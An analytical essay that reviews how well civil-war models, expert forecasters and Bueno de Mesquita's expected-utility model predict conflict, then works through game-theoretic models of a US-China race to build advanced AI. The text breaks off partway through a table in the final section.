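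*Prediction and cross validation*, a set of teaching slides by Kindel (2016), discusses an earlier study of two influential models, one by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler and the other by James Fearon and David Laitin. The slides describe the models' performance in that study as strikingly poor even on the data used to fit them. Kindel then split the data into random quarters, fitted each model to three of them and tested it on the fourth. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's model and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's. Both are well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but ROC curves can make models of rare events look better than they are, so the models could still often be wrong when they predict a conflict.

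*Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) tested the forecasting ability of Fearon and Laitin's model more fairly, using data up to 1999 to forecast civil wars from 2000 to 2009. Thirty-three began in that period.

| Cutoff | Onsets caught, out of 33 | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | 3 | 26 | 10% |
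| 10% | 15 | 256 | 6% |
| 5% | 21 | 508 | 4% |

About 6% of the model's alarms at the 10% cutoff were correct, roughly double the share of all country-years in which civil war began (about 2.5%). Both alarms at the 50% cutoff were for Nigeria, in 2004 and 2009.

The method makes the false alarms look somewhat worse than they are. Ward and colleagues added up each country's risk over successive peaceful years, so a country that crossed the cutoff usually stayed above it and counted as another false alarm each year until a war began. But the ROC score, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, was also lower, at 0.65 for the whole period compared with 0.74 in Kindel's random split. Part of that gap may come from the different methods, but a random split is also an easier test than forecasting later years.

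Ward's group also built forecasts for a US government early warning system that began at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency in 2007. *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the group's blog, Predictive Heuristics, presents the difference between slow and fast variables as the main lesson. The share of a country covered by mountains helps explain why some countries have more civil wars than others, but it can't help predict when wars will happen because it doesn't change from year to year. Records of protests and clashes do change quickly. Alliances and national capabilities also change relatively slowly, which may be one reason they do so little to improve forecasts of war between states.

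With these event records, the group's model predicted 199 of 286 conflict onsets at a 50% cutoff and gave 33 false alarms in the other 1,781 cases. Its recall was 70% and its precision was 86%. But onsets made up 14% of the cases, so the task was much easier than forecasting a war between two given states.

Only four new civil wars began in the period not used to fit the model, and the model gave none of them a high probability. The highest was about one in four, for Senegal in the month before its war started. Syria's was at most one in ten. An official who waited for the model to rate war as probable would have acted too late in all four cases. These low probabilities don't make the model wrong, since some events with a 10% chance should happen.

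The Peace Research Institute Oslo reports a similar pattern for its own forecasts in *Can We Predict Civil War?*. Its model gave a high probability of civil war to most of the countries that had conflicts between 2010 and 2018, with false alarm rates of 0.6% and 3.5% at two cutoffs. The model was much better at identifying the countries than at predicting when a war would break out.

### A better measure of who would win

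The weak results may be partly due to the capability ratio, the usual proxy for P, a government's chance of winning. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing.

They then used machine learning on the same underlying data to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which was about ten times better than the capability ratio at predicting dispute outcomes. The ratio was hardly better than guessing, so a tenfold improvement does not imply accurate forecasts. But the result shows that figures on troops, spending and industry contain much more information about who wins than the standard formula captures. That formula gives its six components equal weight, although nobody has good reason to think that steel production and urban population matter equally in every dispute.

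Many earlier tests therefore used a poor stand-in for one of the theory's main variables. If the measure of P is mostly noise, a correct theory will look weak, and a researcher may attribute the effects of something else to power. Carroll and Kenkel repeated 18 published studies that had included power as a control variable, replacing the old measure with their own. The fit usually improved, on the data used for fitting and on data kept aside.

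They also repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues, which had tested an idea from bargaining theory that the effect of power on conflict depends on how the two states currently divide the benefits. With the new score, conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits had most of the power, contrary to the study's original conclusions.

The bargaining model would predict something close to this, since a state that holds little of a stake but would probably win a war over it has a strong reason to demand more. In the model, this mismatch creates a demand over which bargaining can fail, but it doesn't cause war by itself.

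Carroll and Kenkel's score is based on disputes that occurred, so it may be less informative about pairs of states that never have one, such as those in which the weaker state gives way at once. A useful next test would be to put the new score into the formulas of *The War Trap* and *War and Reason* and see whether they identify attackers better than before.

### How well do people forecast?

Most wars happen for reasons that no dataset of states and years records, so human forecasters might do better than statistical models. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions people made in 1988 and 1997 against what had happened by 2022. The predictions were about whether particular states would openly acquire nuclear weapons and whether particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and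 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists on each topic with generalists, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and generalists 0.057, while a forecaster who knew the true overall frequency and gave it every time would have scored about 0.078. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, against about 0.128 for always giving the overall frequency, so specialist knowledge gave no advantage. The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

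*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reported ROC areas of 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists on nuclear weapons over 25 years. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25. They take up a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps when an outcome has fairly regular causes that an outsider wouldn't notice. A state needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, while borders change for too many different reasons to fit this pattern.

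These scores are not comparable with those for war models. The researchers picked states that might plausibly build a bomb, and in 12% of the 25-year questions the state did so, a rate far above that of war among all pairs of states. The study also covered very few events, and only one state, Pakistan, proliferated within five years of a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues report that, at a 30% cutoff, the specialists' five-year forecasts would have caught 82% of cases of proliferation with a 4% false alarm rate. The 82% means that nine of the eleven specialists in 1997 gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance, and the 4% represents about a dozen mistaken forecasts about other states.

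The follow-up also examines whether neorealism misled the generalists. Neorealism holds that states must defend themselves because no higher authority protects them, so a forecaster who relied on it would expect many threatened states with the necessary technology to build a nuclear bomb. The political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists had thought this way. They did give higher probabilities than the specialists to Japan (10% against 5%), South Korea (10% against 5%) and Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%), none of which had built a bomb by 2022.

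A simpler explanation for the generalists' errors, though, is that people who know little about a subject tend to give every case a middling probability. The generalists also gave 8% to the 12 places that neorealists would not have singled out, where the specialists gave 4%, and they gave lower probabilities than the specialists did to India, Pakistan and North Korea, which did test weapons. Middling guesses would produce nearly all of this pattern without any theory.

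People also often miscalculate how risk builds up over time. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war, which comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over a century if each year is independent. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, and others average them and get 1%. By the same formula, a one in 1,000 annual chance of war comes to about 1% over a decade and about 10% over a century. A risk estimate for a long rivalry is therefore incomplete unless it includes the number of years it covers.

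*Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) argues for keeping score of theorists who take part in high-stakes policy debates. It holds that faulting a theory of international relations for failing to produce exact forecasts is unfair, because such theories describe what happens when other things are equal, and in world politics they never are. A neorealist's forecasting record is therefore weak evidence about whether neorealism is true, but much better evidence about how far to trust that person's claims about a policy's consequences.

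Ward's group is stricter and treats prediction as the gold standard for judging a model's content. Beck and colleagues partly agree, writing that a claimed cause is of dubious validity if it shifts unpredictably over time and so can't help with forecasts. The stricter position suits statistical models, which apply the same equation to every case, so their failures count against the equation and its variables. It suits human forecasters less well, because a person can forecast well by combining a poor theory with good knowledge of a particular country, or forecast badly with a good theory and poor knowledge.

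Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools together choose questions in advance on which they disagree, state how far each result should change their minds, and then publish whether it did. Expected-utility theorists would have to give their probabilities before a crisis ends. If adding their school's reasoning to the base rate and the record of recent conflict produced better forecasts of new cases than either of those alone, they would have stronger evidence than most published tests provide.

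## How accurate were expected-utility forecasts built on expert estimates?

Bueno de Mesquita published forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, using a model that grew out of *The War Trap* rather than the war models themselves. It predicts how a single political decision will turn out, for example who will succeed a leader or how long governments will delay a new rule. Experts supply the data, and a computer works out which players will give way.

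A CIA analyst reported that this model was accurate about 90% of the time, but by the same measure, so were the experts who supplied its data. In the largest comparison with other methods, on decisions in the European Union, the model did worse than a weighted average of the experts' estimates.

### One round of the model

An expert estimates three numbers for each player with a stake in the decision. Position is the outcome the player currently asks for, placed on a scale. Influence is how far the player could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Concern, which Bueno de Mesquita calls salience, is the priority the player gives to the issue.

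Bueno de Mesquita has described the calculations in several papers but has not published the computer code, which his former firm owns. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011) pieced the steps together from those papers in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. The example below follows their version but leaves out its adjustment for attitudes to risk. In the example, three factions in an invented government are deciding what percentage of a border force to withdraw.

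| Faction | Position | Influence | Concern | Influence × concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 0.7 | 35 |

The model starts with a vote between each pair of positions. Each faction backs the position closer to its own, and the weight of its vote is its influence times its concern times the difference between its distances from the two positions. In the vote between 0 and 40, A gives 45 × 40 = 1,800 to 0, while B and C together give 2,200 to 40. Since 40 also beats 100, by 3,900 to 2,100, it is the opening forecast.

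Each faction then considers whether to challenge each of the others. Write D for the distance between the two positions, P for the challenger's chance of winning and s for the target's concern. If the target would otherwise stay put, a challenge is worth

s × [P × D − (1 − P) × D] + (1 − s) × D

The target resists with probability s, and the challenger then wins or loses D. If the target doesn't resist, the challenger gets D. The challenger's chance of winning, P, is its share of the votes between the two positions, so A's chance against B is 1,800 / 4,000 = 0.45.

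| Pair | First faction's chance of winning | Value to first of challenging | Value to second of challenging | Who gives ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.45 | −4 | +7.6 | A, from 0 to 21 |
| A and C | 0.58 | +41.7 | −5 | C, from 100 to 88 |
| B and C | 0.65 | +30.6 | −18 | C, from 100 to 65 |

When only one side expects to gain, the other moves towards it. The fraction of the distance it moves is its expected loss divided by the challenger's expected gain, so A moves 4/7.6 of the way to B, or 21 points. C faces two demands and accepts the one that moves it less, which puts it at 88. With A at 21, B at 40 and C at 88, 40 still wins every vote. In later rounds A and C keep moving towards B, so the forecast stays at 40.

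In this case the game added nothing to the opening vote, but it can change the forecast a great deal. Suppose the expert had put B's influence at 40 and its concern at 0.5. Their product is still 20, so the opening votes are the same, but B is now only half as likely to resist, and challenging it is worth +18 to A. Both sides now expect to gain, and in Scholz and colleagues' version the side that expects to gain more wins outright. B therefore moves to 0, and the forecast drops from 40 to 0. The forecast here depends on whether B is weak and determined or strong and half-interested, which an expert may find hard to judge.

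### Problems with the reconstruction

Scholz and colleagues checked their version of Bueno de Mesquita's model against an example he published in 1994 about how many years European governments would wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. The governments settled on 8.83 years. Bueno de Mesquita had reported forecasts of 8.35 years after one round and 9.05 if the talks continued.

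The reconstruction gave 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6 after the three that followed. The results never settled, so the forecast depended on when the analyst stopped. When the assumed probability that an unchallenged player stays put was lowered from 1 to 0.5, the predicted kind of encounter between the Netherlands and both Belgium and Greece also changed. Scholz and colleagues could not reproduce another example, published in 1997, with either probability.

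The game did improve the emissions forecast. Its forecast of 8.35 years was closer to the real outcome than the weighted average of the original inputs, 7.4 years, or the winner of the opening vote, 7 years. But that vote was nearly a tie. The experts rated Britain's concern at 90 out of 100, and 10 years would have won if they had rated it 94.

### The CIA's 90%

The CIA's version of the model, Policon, was "found to be accurate about 90 percent of the time", according to a 1995 account by Stanley Feder that Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow quote. Feder spent twenty years as a political analyst at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. In an article published by the Hoover Institution, he said that the agency tested the model on scores of issues and made the forecasts before the events. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita 2011) cites Feder for more than 1,700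 cases. That is far more than "scores", so the two numbers may describe different sets of forecasts.

Bueno de Mesquita himself writes that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Feder counted a forecast as "on target" if it was near the right outcome and as a "bull's eye" if it was exactly right. About 90% of the model's forecasts were on target, and about 60% were bull's eyes.

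How often forecasts are on target depends heavily on how wide the target is. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100 and any forecast within 25 points of the outcome is on target. Someone who always guessed 50 would then be on target half the time, without any information.

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the data were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green left out Feder's other finding that the analysts were precisely right only about 30% of the time, half as often as the model. Feder also reported that whenever the model and the analysts disagreed, the model proved correct.

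The claim that the model was right in every disagreement with the analysts is hard to reconcile with their equal scores, because it implies that the analysts were wrong more often. Both can be true only if the disagreements were few or mostly about details within the target area. The gap in precision is therefore better evidence for the model.

Tetlock objected that a 90% hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were and how many false alarms the model gave, since a meteorologist can do as well by predicting no rain in Phoenix. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita replied with a sample of the CIA's questions, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, what Egypt's policy towards Israel would be, and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. These are harder than predicting the weather in Phoenix, though some have only two possible answers. The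 CIA has kept the dates of the forecasts secret, so outsiders can't easily rescore them.

Outsiders can check the forecasts that appeared in journals and books. In 1984, Bueno de Mesquita wrote that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani were best placed to dominate Iranian politics, with a slight advantage for Khamenei. Five years later, Khamenei became Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani became president. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow also list a forecast, published in 1990, that Yasser Arafat would accept a very limited land concession from Israel in exchange for a peace accord.

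Such successes are impressive, but a selection of successes can't show how often the forecasts were right. Bueno de Mesquita refers readers to hundreds of published forecasts without reporting how many came true.

Tetlock credited him with being one of the few social scientists who keep score. Tetlock's more serious objection was that individual experts are easy to beat, and that averaging several experts' forecasts often beats them. The CIA's evaluation, as Feder described it, didn't include a comparison with such an average.

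### The European Union comparison

Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in their book *The European Union Decides* (2006). They asked experts about 66 European Commission proposals on matters such as health warnings on tobacco products. The proposals contained 162 disputed issues, each with its own scale. The researchers then ran competing models on the same data, including the challenge model, which the chapter *Compromise, exchange and challenge in the European Union* identifies as Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model.

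The compromise model was the most accurate, according to *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), the book's closing chapter. This model averages the players' positions, weighting each by power times concern, with no challenges or rounds. In the invented example above, it would forecast 43. The challenge model was much less accurate, only slightly better than models based on the EU's formal voting rules. It had matched or slightly beaten the compromise model in a smaller trial in 1994, which the chapter attributes to luck.

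In a 2011 article, Bueno de Mesquita reported error figures from his own re-run of the same 162 issues. He included a new version of his model and gave separate results for issues he considered better suited to it. The table shows the average error in points on a 100-point scale, with all players given equal influence.

| Issues | Number | Old model | New model | Weighted average of positions | Winner of opening votes |
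| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All issues in the 2006 book | 162 | 30.2 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| New issues, not amendments | 111 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 27.9 |
| No existing policy to fall back on | 37 | 29.4 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Separate set with a fourth input | 9 | 21.5 | 8.9 | 11.8 | 29.4 |

On the full set, the old model's average error was about a third larger than the weighted average's. It was also larger than the opening vote's, so playing the game made the forecasts worse. When Bueno de Mesquita measured influence by formal voting power wherever a majority could decide, the gap was similar, at 30.0 points against 23.7.

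All the methods were sometimes far off, which raises their average errors. The new model's median error on the 162 issues was 12.7 points, compared with 14.4 for the weighted average. Overall, the two performed about equally well.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that the European Union is a poor place to test a model of coercion. Its members bargain constantly, so a government can give way on one issue and expect help on a later one, whereas his model treats each issue separately. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén largely agree. They found a strong norm of unanimous agreement even where a majority could legally outvote the rest, and they think negotiators rarely use threats.

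This defence helps the new model more than the old one. The 37 issues without an existing policy should have been the most contentious, and the new model beat the weighted average on them by 2.5 points. But the old model, which produced the CIA results, still had an error ten points larger than the weighted average's.

Later work hasn't favoured the challenge approach either. Schneider, Finke and Bailer, in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* (2010), found that the best of their bargaining models weighted players by how much they cared about the issue. Its average error on the 162 issues was 19.5 points, three points lower than that of Bueno de Mesquita's new model.

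The data are noisy, and Bueno de Mesquita notes that three-quarters of the recorded outcomes are multiples of ten. Slapin (2014), in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to measurement error when comparing models. Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) replied with simulated data, finding that if EU decisions really followed the formal voting rules, the model based on those rules would have made the best forecasts even with very noisy data. Their result concerns a different model, but it suggests that noise alone is unlikely to explain the challenge model's poor ranking.

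### The later model

Bueno de Mesquita's new version has each pair of players play the game from *War and Reason*, with uncertainty added. Neither player knows whether the other prefers coercion to compromise, or whether it would fight back if coerced. Each starts with even odds on both questions and updates them during play. The model stops when another round would leave the players worse off on the whole. Bueno de Mesquita describes some of these rules, including the stopping rule, as arbitrary choices needed to make the model usable.

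It also needs a fourth input, resolve, which measures how strongly a player prefers holding firm to reaching agreement. Experts had estimated resolve for only nine issues. With those estimates, the model's average error was 8.9 points. When Bueno de Mesquita replaced them with the same middling value for every player, the error rose to 22.2, compared with 11.8 for the weighted average. On these nine issues, the new game beat the weighted average only when it had the experts' estimates of resolve.

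Even the gap between 8.9 and 11.8 could easily be due to chance, because errors varied so much across issues that each average is uncertain by about three points. A fairer test would give the weighted average the same extra information, for example by giving more weight to players who refuse to compromise.

In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita also ran the new model without expert estimates. He gave it 1980 data for about 100 countries, with GDP as a proxy for influence, and projected how democratic each would be in every year up to 2008. From 1981 to 1990, the model's average error was 16 points on a 100-point scale, twice that of assuming no change. From 2001 to 2008, its average error was 19 points, compared with 29 for assuming no change.

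He published this test in 2010, when he already knew that many countries had become more democratic after the Cold War. "No change" is also a weak baseline for that period, because any method that predicted a gradual spread of democracy would probably have beaten it.

### Inputs or game?

Most of the accuracy seems to come from the inputs. In the CIA's tests, the experts got the general direction right as often as the model did. The model was more precise, but besides running the game, its procedure made analysts break a political question down into players, positions, influence and concern. Feder credited the way analysts provided the data with helping them avoid traps such as expecting the future to look like the past. Scholz and colleagues point out that Bueno de Mesquita has not published his method for collecting these estimates, so nobody else can test that part separately.

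The EU comparison separates the effect of the game from that of the expert estimates, because every method used the same estimates. The old game made the forecasts less accurate, and the new one improved them little or not at all without the fourth input. Averaging the other three inputs would have been about as accurate as the best version of the game that used the same data.

That result is less informative about confrontations, in which threats are credible and talks may collapse. The European data include only proposals that ended in a decision, not those that the Commission withdrew or the governments postponed, so they can't show whether the game predicts bargaining failures well, which is what a forecaster of war most needs to know.

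## How do current models of an AI race between states work?

Most current models of an AI race are games between two governments, usually those of the United States and China. Each government can rush or hold back. Rushing gives it a better chance of getting advanced AI first but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. The models give different predictions about whether governments will rush, and much of the difference comes from the values modellers assign to a few quantities, such as how bad the disaster would be compared with losing the race. AI race modellers mostly choose these values themselves, whereas Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts at least started with expert estimates for every player.

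The prize in these models is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all mental work that matters to the economy or the military. In some it is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all such work.

### Trading safety for speed

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model in which rival teams skimp on safety to finish first. Two preliminary drafts from the Centre for the Governance of AI extended the idea to states in 2022.

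Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that gradually learn more about a risky technology. The technology is safe at the highest of three levels of knowledge. Below that level, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, at the middle level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The winner's payoff is 0, a disaster gives both states −1, and the loser gets −e, where e measures the hostility between them. Stafford and colleagues assume e is less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

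One prediction is that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one of the draft's examples, e is 0.3 and the weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time. Suppose two states are level at the middle stage and the powerful version causes a disaster 22% of the time. By my calculation, both can then settle on the weaker version, and the overall chance of disaster is about 9%. If researchers reduce the 22% to 20%, both states switch to the powerful version and the overall chance rises to about 21%. Safety research would have to cut the powerful version's risk below about 8% to bring the overall chance below the original 9%.

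Stafford and colleagues also question the idea that close races are the most dangerous. In their model, a state that is hopelessly behind doesn't cut corners, but one that is moderately behind may gamble on a technology it barely understands if it is hostile enough and the technology has a decent chance of working. In another of their examples, a laggard's gamble causes a disaster 11% of the time, but a laggard that catches up can deploy something equally capable with a 1% risk, so catching up makes the race safer. When hostility is only moderate, the laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up, so a close race is riskier. Greater hostility never lowers the risk in their model.

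The other draft, Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), examines whether a leader could persuade a laggard to drop out of the race by sharing some of its discoveries. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to finish first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

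Paying the laggard in cash works less well than sharing knowledge. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

The outcome depends heavily on the size of the lead. In one example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a lead of three or more, the leader has too little to fear to keep sharing. If AI's near-term benefits are small, however, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal.

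Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some states also held back because an ally's nuclear weapons protected them. The treaty is good evidence that states will accept such a bargain, but one treaty isn't enough to test the prediction about the size of the lead.

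### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often call it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Others call it a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race otherwise.

The table shows one state's payoffs, using the stag hunt numbers in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Changing one number turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

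| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 in a stag hunt, 4 in a prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

In the stag hunt, if both states hold back, neither has a reason to switch alone, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2. The same is true if both are racing, because a state that switched alone would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Restraint is therefore possible in a stag hunt but not guaranteed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back has no effect unless someone can enforce it.

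*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, quotes two pessimistic arguments. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a state a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, so any arms control deal would be very unstable. Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence is a poor guide because a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence amounts to using it and would leave the loser no way to retaliate. Ash concluded that the risk of doom would have to be well above 50% to deter anyone.

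*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models in strategic situations, also treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, and it treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the same model can produce different kinds of game, depending on its inputs. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives a payoff of A and the other country receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a baseline country facing an accelerated one wins with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, c is subtracted from both payoffs to represent the risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

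If the rival chooses baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table shows one country's payoffs for two values of c.

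| | Rival baseline, c = 1 | Rival accelerated, c = 1 | Rival baseline, c = 3 | Rival accelerated, c = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 6 | 3.4 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Accelerated | 6.6 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |

Since x can't be below zero, the gain from accelerating is never more than half the difference between A and B. So if the shared cost is more than half the difference between first and second place, the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, however much faster an accelerated programme is.

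Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium at any value of c only because Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country causes the full cost and a second adds nothing. If two accelerating countries caused twice the cost, a country facing an accelerating rival in the c = 3 game would get 0 by accelerating and 1.4 by holding back. Holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. They list this assumption among those that future work could change.

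*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a simpler game, in which restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence at all. Not building is worth 0 to both sides. A state that builds alone loses control of the AI with probability q, which costs both sides D, and otherwise wins W. Building alone is therefore worth

(1 − q)W − qD

This is negative, making the game a stag hunt, if q is above W / (W + D). That threshold is 50%, roughly Ash's figure, if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Ash's conclusion therefore depends on a fairly mild view of how bad doom would be.

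The post correctly points out that the crossover doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, but this does affect how much a state needs to trust its rival. Suppose W is 1, D is 9, q is 20%, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If the payoff for losing is −1, a state should hold back when it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that its rival will too. If the payoff for losing is −5, it needs to be 71% sure. If the payoff is −1 but q is 12%, only just above the crossover, it needs to be 81% sure.

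In Abraham and colleagues' game, the confidence a country needs is (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c, which is 53% in the example with c = 3. When c falls below 1.6, the formula gives more than 100%, so no amount of trust is enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Asking how much trust a government needs is more useful than asking which game it is playing, because even a stag hunt will usually end in a race if it requires 95% confidence.

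The two governments may also see different games. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a government that puts q at 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 20% sees a stag hunt. The government with the lower estimate will race whatever it expects its rival to do, and if the rival knows this, it should race too. The post cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the risk at 10% or more, as evidence that decision-makers take it seriously. But both run AI companies, and the players in this game are governments.

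### Repeated play, new weapons and shared risk

Governments can change course as the race goes on, so Abraham and colleagues also built a repeated version of their model. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, each country earns a return on its existing AI. The countries could both choose baseline until either one accelerates, after which both would accelerate in every round.

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. In the example with c = 1, a country that accelerates gains 1.6 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If the rival responds after one year, the expected gain is 0.16, while the permanent race that follows lowers the country's payoff by 1. Restraint is therefore stable, even though the one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma.

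This result could easily change. If AGI had a 70% chance of arriving within the year, the gain would be worth 1.12 and accelerating would be the better choice. The same would be true if better products or weapons gave the accelerating country an extra 1 in that first year. The threat works only if the rival notices in time, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasise ways for each side to verify the other's actions.

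*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, develops a game between the United States and China in stages. In the one-shot version, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also focus on sabotage, but as a deterrent to any state that tries to dominate AI.

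Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, each of which makes competition more intense and less stable. Finally, Root adds shared catastrophic risks that build up over time, from misuse, proliferation or AI that pursues the wrong goals. These risks could give the two states a reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

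Putting such additions into the game in the first table, starting from the prisoner's dilemma, shows how they can work. The numbers are invented.

| Addition | Change to the payoffs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated play | None, but each side punishes racing by racing for ever | Restraint is stable if a state values the next round at least 33% as much as this one |
| Wonder weapon in the repeated game | Racing alone pays 20 instead of 4 | The 33% rises to 89% |
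| Shared catastrophe in the one-shot game | Everyone loses 2 if anyone races | Racing alone pays 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a stag hunt |
| Pre-emptive strike added to that stag hunt | A state that holds back while its rival races gets −6 instead of −2 | The confidence it needs in its rival rises from 50% to 83% |

Repetition helps cooperation in this example, whereas Root finds that it makes competition worse. Both results are possible. Abraham and colleagues note that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. A race that both states expect to end soon with a decisive breakthrough is somewhat similar.

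Shared risk makes cooperation possible in both Root's model and the one by Abraham and colleagues. Risk builds up over time in Root's model, so a government that looks only at the coming year could reasonably ignore a risk that would deter it over two decades.

### Racing despite a likely catastrophe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first appeared in December 2025) is much more pessimistic, concluding that making a catastrophe worse doesn't deter states from racing towards it. In its model, two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI now or let the other go first.

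Write V for the value of AGI, I for the cost of deploying it, π for the probability that it is safe, and D for the damage to each side if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. However large D is, a state does better by deploying first whenever πV is more than I, that is, when V is above I/π.

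A nuclear first strike works differently in Tan's comparison, because a state that doesn't strike stays at peace, which is worth 0. Here, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. A state strikes only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is more than 0, so V must be above

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

This threshold rises with D, which is why the prospect of nuclear retaliation deters. The formula also gives the value at which deploying AGI would be worthwhile, ignoring the rival. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where states deploy although they expect to lose by it.

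Suppose deployment costs 1 and has a 50% chance of being safe, D is 100, and V is 50. Deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −50. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, but each deploys to avoid the −50.

The weak point is the value of waiting, because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy, and at the same level of risk. The last two columns of the table each relax one part of this assumption, still with I = 1 and π = 0.5. In one, there is a 10% chance that neither state deploys if the first waits. In the other, the rival always deploys, but only after another year of safety research.

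| Damage (D) | Tan's AI threshold | Nuclear first-strike threshold | AI threshold if the rival is 90% likely to deploy | AI threshold if the rival takes another year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
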